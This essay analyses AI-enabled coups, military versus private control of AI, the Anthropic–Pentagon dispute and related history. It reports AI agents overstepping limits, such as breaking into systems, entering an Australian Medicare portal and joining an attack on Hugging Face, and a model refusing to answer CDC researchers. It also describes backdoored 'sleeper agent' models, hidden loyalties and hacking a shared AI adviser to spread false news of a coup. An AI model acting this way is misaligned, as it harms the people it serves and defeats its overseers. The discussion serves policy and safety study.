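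Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled a widely used list of coups, which they define as attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government. They count 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 36.5 per cent of the attempts and the Americas 31.9 per cent, while Europe had only 2.6 per cent, or about a dozen. Their definition excludes seizures of power by company executives, who are not part of the state, and self-coups by presidents, who already lead the government, so the success rate of about one half does not cover them.

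The success rate of coup attempts also doesn't mean that a typical government has an even chance of falling. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept. In a simplified version, a plotter gains *B* from success, loses *L* from failure, and succeeds with probability *p*. The plotter acts if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently if *p* is above *L*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* and *L* are equal, plotters act only when *p* is above one half. A plot against a stable government may never reach those odds, in which case no one attempts it.

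On this account, a technology that helped plotters would mainly cause more attempts and might hardly change the success rate. Capozza's argument is theoretical, but *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a statistical study of coups and self-coups, also finds that the expected chance of success strongly affects how often people try.

Coups are less common in wealthy countries and in democracies. John Londregan and Keith Poole estimated in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990) that coups were about 20 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. The United States has never had a military coup. Soldiers in established democracies are loyal to democratic institutions and expect the same of other soldiers, so a plotter would find it very hard to persuade anyone that the army had changed sides.

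Elected leaders are now a more realistic danger in such countries. Nancy Bermeo argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that open coups have become less common, while leaders who weaken the checks on their own power have become a greater concern. South Korea came close to a self-coup on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out of the chamber, and that he had not carried out the order. Within hours, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

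### Strong armies and rival forces

A government needs an army strong enough to defend it, but such an army can also overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argue that foreign threats need not make coups more likely, even though they force rulers to strengthen their armies. Officers who overthrow a government under threat must then defeat the foreign enemy themselves, which gives them a reason to stay loyal.

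In an example with invented numbers, ruling the country is worth 1 to the officers and serving the government is worth 0.5, but both are worth nothing if a foreign enemy conquers the country. A coup has a 60% chance of succeeding, and a failed coup leaves the officers with nothing.

| Situation | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign enemy | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Strong enemy; the country survives with probability 0.8 if the army is loyal and 0.5 after a coup | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
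| The same enemy, but AI raises the chance of surviving after a coup to 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a strong enemy keeps officers loyal. The danger of a coup comes when the officers and the ruler disagree about the threat. The ruler may think the enemy is strong and assume that the officers have good reason to stay loyal, while the officers know that the enemy is weak.

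Military command of AI could cause such a disagreement, since the officers in charge would probably know more than the president about their own systems and a rival's progress. If AI also made the officers confident of defending the country after a coup, the foreign threat would no longer keep them loyal (last row of the table). But the model assumes that officers will attempt a coup whenever they expect to gain from it, and American officers have shown little sign of thinking this way.

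Many rulers protect themselves by creating presidential guards, militias or armed police to balance the regular army, a practice known as counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), which covers 110 countries over 50 years, found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had rival forces. But creating a new force can anger the army and provoke a coup attempt, and a coup that meets armed resistance is more likely to turn into a civil war. The officers who overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966 resented, among other things, his favoured guard regiment.

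Her findings suggest that dividing military AI between rival organisations would help, but that the transition could be dangerous. Officers who learned that the president was building a drone force under his personal command might attempt a coup before it was ready. If both sides had autonomous weapons, a failed coup could be much more destructive than Tejero's.

Failed coups can also strengthen a dictator. Timoneda and his colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that leaders who survived a coup attempt often quickly took power from their own allies. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars did not have this effect. A leader who survived a plot might also demand sole control of military AI. The study covers only dictatorships, however, and in a democracy, courts and a legislature might prevent a leader from taking such control.

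### What advanced AI could change

The most detailed account of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They think such systems are plausible within five or ten years. Their central claim is that a small group, or even one person, could use them to take over a country without the support of many others.

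Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders and officials, each with an 80 per cent chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 1 per cent. If AI did most of their work and the plot needed only three people, the chance would be about 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real officers watch one another, so once a few have joined a plot the rest may follow. But a large group contains people who might refuse, warn others or delay, whereas a thousand copies of one AI model would probably all respond to an order in the same way.

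Forethought describes how a government could end up with AI loyal to one leader even if nobody is planning a coup. In its scenario, a defence ministry buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state argues that the robots must obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but do not specify which comes first. Years later he gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

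Some rulers would want such systems from the start. Xi Jinping has removed many of China's senior generals, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking officer. A leader who distrusts his officers this much has an obvious reason to want machines that cannot conspire. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the American think tank CNAS, reports that the People's Liberation Army has been seeking to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems.

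AI could also have hidden loyalties. A company executive might have a model trained to serve him secretly. That model might then help build later models with the same loyalty, including ones the army buys. Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Those models were still far from being able to plan a seizure of power while passing every test, and Forethought concedes that it would currently be difficult to put secret loyalties into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

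The remaining danger is that a few people could have AI far more capable than everyone else's. They might have good reasons to keep it to themselves, since it could help terrorists or foreign spies. Automation would also reduce the number of researchers who needed access. Perhaps only a handful of executives or officials would then know what the best system could do. The secrecy that protects the project from China would also make it easier for the project's own leaders to misuse the AI.

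Exclusive access could even help with an ordinary coup. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would be Singh's "making a fact" without having to capture a television station. Commanders who would normally telephone one another might find it harder to discover the truth if they trusted the AI.

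Present military AI is much more limited. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war against Iran, with AI helping to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. It predicts that AI agents will take over more work in logistics, maintenance and cyberattacks over the next few years. These systems reduce the number of analysts and planners a commander needs, but a coup would still require people to occupy buildings and arrest politicians. Forethought points out that even a partly automated army could be dangerous, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

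Soldiers' willingness to refuse orders is not a fully reliable safeguard. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities arrested him, and his army went without him. A well-designed AI system might refuse an illegal order more consistently than frightened soldiers do, and AI could help investigators uncover plots. Whether AI makes coups easier therefore depends partly on who decides what it will refuse to do.

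### Officers, presidents and chief executives

Each possible usurper starts with some of what a seizure of power requires.

| Possible usurper | Already has | Lacks | Who could stop the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officers | Troops, weapons, bases and secure communications | Legal authority to govern, and the agreement of other commanders | Other commanders, their own troops, the president, the public |
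| Head of government | Legal command of the armed forces and civil service, and an elected office | Enough people willing to carry out illegal orders | Officers and officials who refuse, the legislature, courts, voters |
| Company executives | The leading models, engineers and data centres | Armed force and any legal authority over the public | The police and armed forces, regulators, rival companies, their own staff |

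Who controls the AI research determines how hard it would be for each of them to get what is missing.

| Possible usurper | Military command | Civilian agency | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officers | Control the AI and the weapons | Must obtain the AI from another part of the government | Can use what companies sell them, within the contract |
| Head of government | Can give orders about both through one chain of command | Must get two organisations to cooperate | Must persuade, buy from or compel a company |
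| Company executives | Become contractors or employees under military supervision | Become contractors or employees under civilian supervision | Control the AI but have no army |

Military command puts the AI, the weapons and the secrecy rules in the same hierarchy. A general who ran the research could decide which officers see the best systems, and could use military classification to keep the details from Congress and the press. He would still need other commanders not to intervene, but if his project designed the systems they used, he might be able to mislead them or disable those systems.

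For an American president, the advantage would be greater, because he already commands the armed forces legally. A self-coup requires soldiers to obey or stay silent, which is a normal part of their job. In June 2020 Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, publicly opposed using active-duty troops against protesters in American cities. President Trump dismissed him that November. Esper's objection mattered because the president needed an organisation of people to carry out the idea. AI that took orders directly from the White House could make such an official much less important.

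A civilian agency would put some distance between the AI and the army. The Atomic Energy Commission did this in the late 1940s by keeping custody of complete bombs, although it relied on soldiers to guard them. An agency could refuse to supply a model for an illegal purpose, and its staff could warn Congress. But the president could replace its director, and a civilian director could also become a danger. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a single national project is a scientist who fears Pentagon officials, among others. He replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, secretly makes the army's new systems loyal to him, and surrounds the White House with combat robots.

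Private control keeps AI research and armed force furthest apart. An executive who wanted to take over a country would have to build an army, hack the existing one or corrupt the systems it buys. The country's army would remain outside the company and could stop him if its own AI was trustworthy. Competing companies could also expose one another's plots.

The law restrains the chief executive of an AI company less than a general in several ways. He swears no oath to the Constitution and needs no Senate confirmation. Congress can question him, but it does not approve his budget, and no inspector general examines his company. Most of the Constitution's limits on searches and censorship apply to the government, not to private firms. His employees can resign, but he can replace them without explaining himself to anyone. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects some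 employees who report catastrophic risks, which it defines mainly by the number of deaths and the amount of property damage. An employee who suspected that an AI system had a hidden loyalty would have to argue that it could lead to that much harm.

In the United States, the choice between military and private control depends mainly on whether one is more worried about a president or a chief executive seizing power. The president, unlike a chief executive, already has an army, and recent threats to established democracies have come mostly from people in his position. No company has ever taken over a large modern state. Moving AI into the Pentagon would therefore reduce the danger from companies, which is more speculative, but increase the danger from presidents, which is better documented. This judgement would change if one company gained a very large lead and the state could no longer inspect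 or resist it.

### Unlawful orders

Military law is the usual answer to fears of a coup, but it works better against flagrant crimes than in a constitutional crisis, when a president may have lawyers ready to defend what he is doing. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and service members must obey only lawful orders. However, the *Manual for Courts-Martial* tells them to presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who refuses an order takes a serious risk, because a military judge will decide only afterwards whether it was lawful.

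The rule has also become politically contentious. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies reminded troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious, and the Pentagon opened an investigation into one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain. Earlier that year Hegseth had removed the top military lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, whose staffs advise commanders on whether orders are legal.

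None of this specifies what an AI system should do. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It makes people responsible for following the law but does not require the weapon to recognise or refuse an unlawful order. In its defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action to carry out. That declaration concerns only nuclear weapons, so it would not prevent a president from using drones against a legislature.

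Theo Lipsky, an army officer who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, addressed this gap in an essay for War on the Rocks. According to a summary by the Lebanese outlet Lebanon24, he thinks the United States now has to keep its army aligned with the constitutional order and its army's AI aligned with human goals and values. He sees the army and its AI as similar because both can do great harm, need some independence to be useful and are hard to supervise, and because people judge both largely by how they perform in training. Peter Feaver's account of officers as agents who may depart from civilian wishes therefore has to include another agent, AI, whose reasoning even its users may not understand.

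Lipsky gives the Pentagon two options. It could add standing instructions to commercial models so that they reflect the Constitution, the law and military policy. Or officers and AI developers could write rules for military models together and use them from the start of training. He considers the second more ambitious. It would probably also be harder for a single official to undo, since removing instructions is easier than retraining a model.

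He also compares the US Constitution with the constitution Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models. In his view, Anthropic's is mostly about values and has too little of the firm rules and division of powers that make the American one effective. But Briefly's *How much control should the US government have over AI* quotes its aim of preventing a global takeover by AI systems or by a group of people. Such documents can affect behaviour. Lawfare reports Anthropic's finding that training on this one produced improvements that lasted through later training. However, another Lawfare article notes that it does not apply to the company's special-purpose models, so a model made for the armed forces might not have the same limits.

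Lipsky and Forethought appear to disagree about how much a machine should decide. Lipsky thinks officers should keep making the decisions that require human judgement about force, because AI cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. Forethought wants autonomous military systems to refuse some orders even when a leader insists they are legal. Such refusals would check a leader who had replaced the officers, but elected leaders might reasonably object to an army that ruled on constitutional law itself. As a compromise, the system could stop and seek approval from several named officials when an order involved the legislature, the courts or domestic opponents. This would work only if those officials understood the system well enough to question it, and Lipsky warns that officers who rely too heavily on AI may lose this ability.

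Contract terms could also forbid AI from helping with a coup. Forethought favors such terms because a government cannot change a contract by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how weak this protection can be. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that after the company refused to allow its products to be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Hegseth named it a supply-chain risk and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A statutory rule would be harder for an administration to bargain away.

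### Oversight, divided access and audits

Legislators could supervise a military AI project directly. Lipsky recommends borrowing from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and creating either a select committee of Congress or a commission drawn from several parts of the government. Either body would set limits on military AI and monitor its development, and it would exist for a fixed period so that it did not develop permanent interests of its own. He also worries that civilian officials might misuse military AI. A commission made up only of people the president could dismiss would do little to prevent that.

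*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block important decisions in a government-run project, such as training a new model or giving one wider permissions. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks, and another division would plan for emergencies, including a power grab from inside the project. Board members would need protection from dismissal, which may be difficult because the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to limit when the president can fire officials.

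Staff would need a safe way to report wrongdoing. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative to speak for anonymous staff. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system from 1959 that cut the time intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had sole authority to transmit CRITIC messages to senior officials. Under the same arrangement, a warning about a plot inside a Pentagon project would have to pass through the Pentagon, and it would go to the president even if the president were the plotter. An effective channel would also have to reach congressional leaders of both parties and perhaps a court.

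Dividing access to military AI would make a secret plot harder. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the armed forces use systems from several independent developers, so that one hidden loyalty or security flaw could not affect every system. It also recommends sharing the best planning and analytical systems with overseers in Congress and elsewhere. Military commanders would have reasons to resist these measures, because each additional approval slows a response and each additional user could leak secrets. Eisenhower's delegation of nuclear authority suggests that in a prolonged confrontation, presidents and officers may come to value speed more than divided control.

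Audits could detect some hidden loyalties, provided the auditors have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. A military project could easily put outside auditors in the fourth team's position by classifying the data. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the training code and the record of changes to it too. The concealed goal in the experiment was much simpler than a political loyalty, and no powerful official was trying to stop the teams from finding it.

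## Is a private company less likely than a state to cause a conflict?

A private AI company is less likely than a state to start a war on purpose, because it has no army and no legal right to use force. It can still contribute to one by accident, by lobbying or by supplying a state that fights. It also has little control over what armed forces do with a model they already have. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and within hours American forces were using its models in a war against Iran.

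### How a company differs from a state

| | AI company | State | Effect of private control on the risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Owns buildings on land that states govern | Governs and defends land | Lowers it |
| Armed force | Security guards | Army, navy, air force and police | Lowers it |
| Legal authority to use force | The same right of self-defence as anyone else | National self-defence and policing | Lowers it |
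| Aims | Profit, market share and its leaders' beliefs | Security, territory, prestige and its leaders' hold on office | Probably lowers it |
| Owners, staff and customers | Often in many countries | Mostly its own citizens | Lowers it if the ties reach the rival country |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets, but it must show customers its products | Classified research, with criminal penalties for leaks | Probably lowers it |
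| Who can punish it | Its own government, courts, investors and customers | Voters, and foreign states through sanctions or war | Unclear |
| Agreements with a foreign government | Contracts that its own government can override | Treaties | Raises it |

A company has no territory or army, so it has little to gain from a war and no means of fighting one, though its aims are harder to judge. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that trade leads to peace because trading nations come to need each other. OpenAI has a large Japanese shareholder, SoftBank, and customers around the world, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. The commercial ties are therefore weakest between the United States and China, the two countries most likely to fight over AI.

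Some executives also see themselves as part of a contest between states. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that AI should help democracies defeat their "autocratic adversaries". He favours strong controls on chip exports, and says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A company with no army can still press its government to act against a rival. The United Fruit Company lobbied Washington against Guatemala's land reform before the CIA organised a coup there in 1954, although many historians think fear of communism mattered more to American officials.

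A private developer can choose to give up part of its lead without an order from the state, even though competition may push it to take risks. According to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that each new Anthropic model would get six more weeks of safety work before large-scale training. Anthropic estimates its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to twelve months. But the policy runs only until January, when the company will review it. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and investors may be less patient if a competitor catches up.

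A company's own government and customers can punish it more effectively than a foreign state can. The American government can fine or close an American company, and customers can leave it. China can do little to a company that has no sales or offices there, so it would have to complain to Washington or retaliate against another target. China also could not rely on the company's promises, since American law could force the company to break them.

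### Companies that made war

The English and Dutch East India Companies are the main historical evidence against the idea that companies are peaceful. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman call them "company-states", because they pursued profit for shareholders while using powers that normally belong to governments. The Dutch company's 1602 charter let it build forts, keep soldiers and make treaties in Asia in the name of the Dutch Republic. In 1661 Charles II gave the English company the right to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers.

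The Dutch and English East India Companies both used their powers to wage war. In 1621 the Dutch company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, conquered the Banda Islands to secure a monopoly on nutmeg, and his forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants. The English company fought the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, lost, and paid a fine. After winning the Battle of Plassey in 1757, it took over Bengal's land taxes, which paid for further wars. By the early nineteenth century it had more than 200,000 soldiers.

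Company officials could also damage relations between their home governments. In 1623, when England and the Dutch Republic were at peace, Dutch company officials on the island of Ambon tortured and executed ten Englishmen whom they accused of plotting to seize a fort. English writers and politicians used the killings to stir up hatred of the Dutch for decades, including during later wars between the two countries.

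The profit motive did not reliably restrain these companies. Directors in London often disliked wars because they were expensive. But a letter could take half a year to reach India, and officials there could win land and personal fortunes before anyone stopped them. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered large parts of India despite the directors' complaints about the cost.

A charter also did not always lead to conquest. The 1670 charter of the Hudson's Bay Company gave it similar powers, but the company mostly kept the peace with the Indigenous peoples of what is now Canada because it depended on them for furs. It did fight French forces and a competing fur company. Whether a company-state went to war depended on what it could gain by force as well as on what its charter allowed.

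AI companies have none of the powers that made these wars possible. They can't raise troops, tax a population, run courts or sign treaties, and no government has given them a foreign territory to exploit. The East India Companies therefore give little reason to think that OpenAI or Google would start a war, but they are good evidence that private ownership does not prevent one if a state delegates its right to use force. Some American politicians want to delegate this right on a small scale. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the president license private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, as governments once licensed privateers to capture enemy ships.

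The directors in London were responsible for people they could not watch. AI developers are in a similar position, with or without a charter, because they now run large numbers of agents that act faster than their staff can check.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Elon Musk's company SpaceX is a modern example of a private company whose decisions have affected a war. It switched on its satellite internet service, Starlink, in Ukraine in February 2022, days after the Russian invasion, and Ukrainian units came to rely on the service for communications and flying drones.

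In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to guide explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, where Starlink did not work. Musk refused to extend coverage there and later said that doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, reported that Musk feared a nuclear response. Isaacson originally wrote that Musk had switched off the service during the attack, but then corrected this. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown around Kherson in autumn 2022, and that this disrupted a Ukrainian attempt to surround Russian troops. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

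Musk refused to enable Starlink for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet in Crimea because he wanted to prevent escalation. This is some evidence that a private owner can be more cautious than a government at war. But he may have overestimated the danger, since Russia did not use nuclear weapons when Ukraine attacked the same fleet with sea drones on 29 October 2022. Musk had no intelligence service to check his fears and no duty to explain himself to Ukrainian or American voters. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave American officials more influence over a service that Ukraine's army could not do without.

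### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The fullest public account of what went wrong is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which became known as the company's red lines.

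In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the red lines. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months.

Relations worsened after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude, whether the raid had involved Claude. Michael said on a podcast that he was alarmed by the thought of the software refusing to work in the middle of the next operation (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic called the inquiry routine. The judge in California, Rita Lin, found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon Anthropic did not object to the use of its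 tools in the raid.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Claude was then the only AI model that the armed forces used for their most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that the two threats contradicted each other because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

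The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, as Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Toh and Mullins (2026) explain in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military's Maven targeting system, which has supported strikes in Iran, includes language models from Anthropic and other companies. Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the armed forces.

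Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
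| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The judges also read the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. Lin had noted that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

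The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the broader measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

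### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use of its AI for "all lawful purposes", but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Its national security principles of 8 July, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), exclude those two uses and "high-stakes automated decisions". In them, OpenAI also says that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone".

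On paper, OpenAI's limits look at least as strict as Anthropic's, but they differ in who defines them. The contract language that OpenAI published in February barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that did not depend on the Pentagon's own rules. OpenAI answered that its contract referred to the law and policies in force when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits later by rewriting a directive. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the full contract and some knowledge of how the Pentagon applies it.

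### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's main argument is that a company makes policy without a democratic mandate when it adds its own restrictions. Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the detailed rules. Michael made this argument in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), and he pointed out that laws on surveillance and regulations on autonomous weapons already exist. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and another executive might have worse reasons for a veto. An executive who owned factories in China, for example, might want to limit what American forces could do in a war over Taiwan.

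Michael also raised a practical objection, telling Pirate Wires (2026) that he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need. By his account, when he asked Anthropic what would happen if hypersonic missiles were approaching and officers had 90 seconds to act, the company offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called each time. Anthropic has called this account "patently false". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a related point after the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

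Anthropic agreed that officers should make operational decisions. Amodei argued that the red lines covered two broad uses and had never stopped a particular mission. He thought the law on surveillance was out of date because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection on weapons was mainly technical. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but said that current models were too unreliable, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. He also told CBS News that companies in a free market can offer different products, so the Pentagon could buy from someone else if it disliked Anthropic's terms.

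The democratic argument would be very strong against a company that tried to choose which battles the army fought, but it is weaker against a supplier that openly refuses two uses and offers to help its customer switch to a competitor. Congress had not required AI companies to accept "any lawful use", a phrase that came from Hegseth's January memorandum. If Congress passed a law on military AI, Anthropic would have much less reason to insist on its own rules.

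Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, which contradicts Michael's fear that the company could switch Claude off during an operation. The government's lawyers dropped that claim. But Anthropic does decide how to train the next version, including what it will refuse to do, and the appeals court thought this was enough to create a risk. A refusal trained into the model is harder for officers to get around in an emergency than a contract term, which they can ignore.

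Neither red line concerned the decision to attack Iran. Limits on autonomous weapons might prevent some accidental escalation, especially escalation caused by a model misidentifying a target. They would not stop a president from starting a war, and they would achieve little if the Pentagon could buy a similar model without those limits.

### How independent is private control?

The dispute suggests that private control protects a company's research better than it protects its rules on military use. The Pentagon did not tell Anthropic what to study, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused his demand, kept operating and won in one court. An officer running a military laboratory would have had no comparable right to refuse.

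But Anthropic told the appeals court that refusing could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A smaller company might have given in. The court's ruling also makes the threat more useful against other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that officials could now apply a power associated with hostile suppliers to any American company whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm could be a supply-chain risk for refusing to send unprotected staff into a war zone.

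A government can also depend on a company's products, which gives it a reason not to destroy the company. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials planned to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. Later that month Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Other parts of the government had meanwhile become interested in Anthropic's Mythos model, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency was using it. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that approved government cybersecurity teams could use the newest version through Amazon's cloud service.

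Toh and Mullins want the government to keep buying commercial models but rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee important parts of its AI systems, especially the data behind targeting decisions. This would make the Pentagon less dependent on a few suppliers without giving officers control of frontier research, and it would be a much smaller step than the nationalisation some politicians propose.

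The dispute gives Chinese planners another reason to doubt that private ownership makes a model harmless, because the United States used Claude in a war while trying to punish the company that made it.

### When company agents enter foreign systems

Private ownership does not prevent accidents that cross borders. Australia's government said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had entered a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. This is the most important case so far for relations between states, because a private American company's software entered a foreign government's computer system. Australia, a close ally of the United States, had little reason to suspect a deliberate American attack.

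Several other incidents did not involve a foreign government. METR, which tests AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during faulty tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. According to Dima, Google and Meta have also reported models that took unexpected or forbidden actions during testing. Dima writes that none of the industry's incidents had yet had major consequences.

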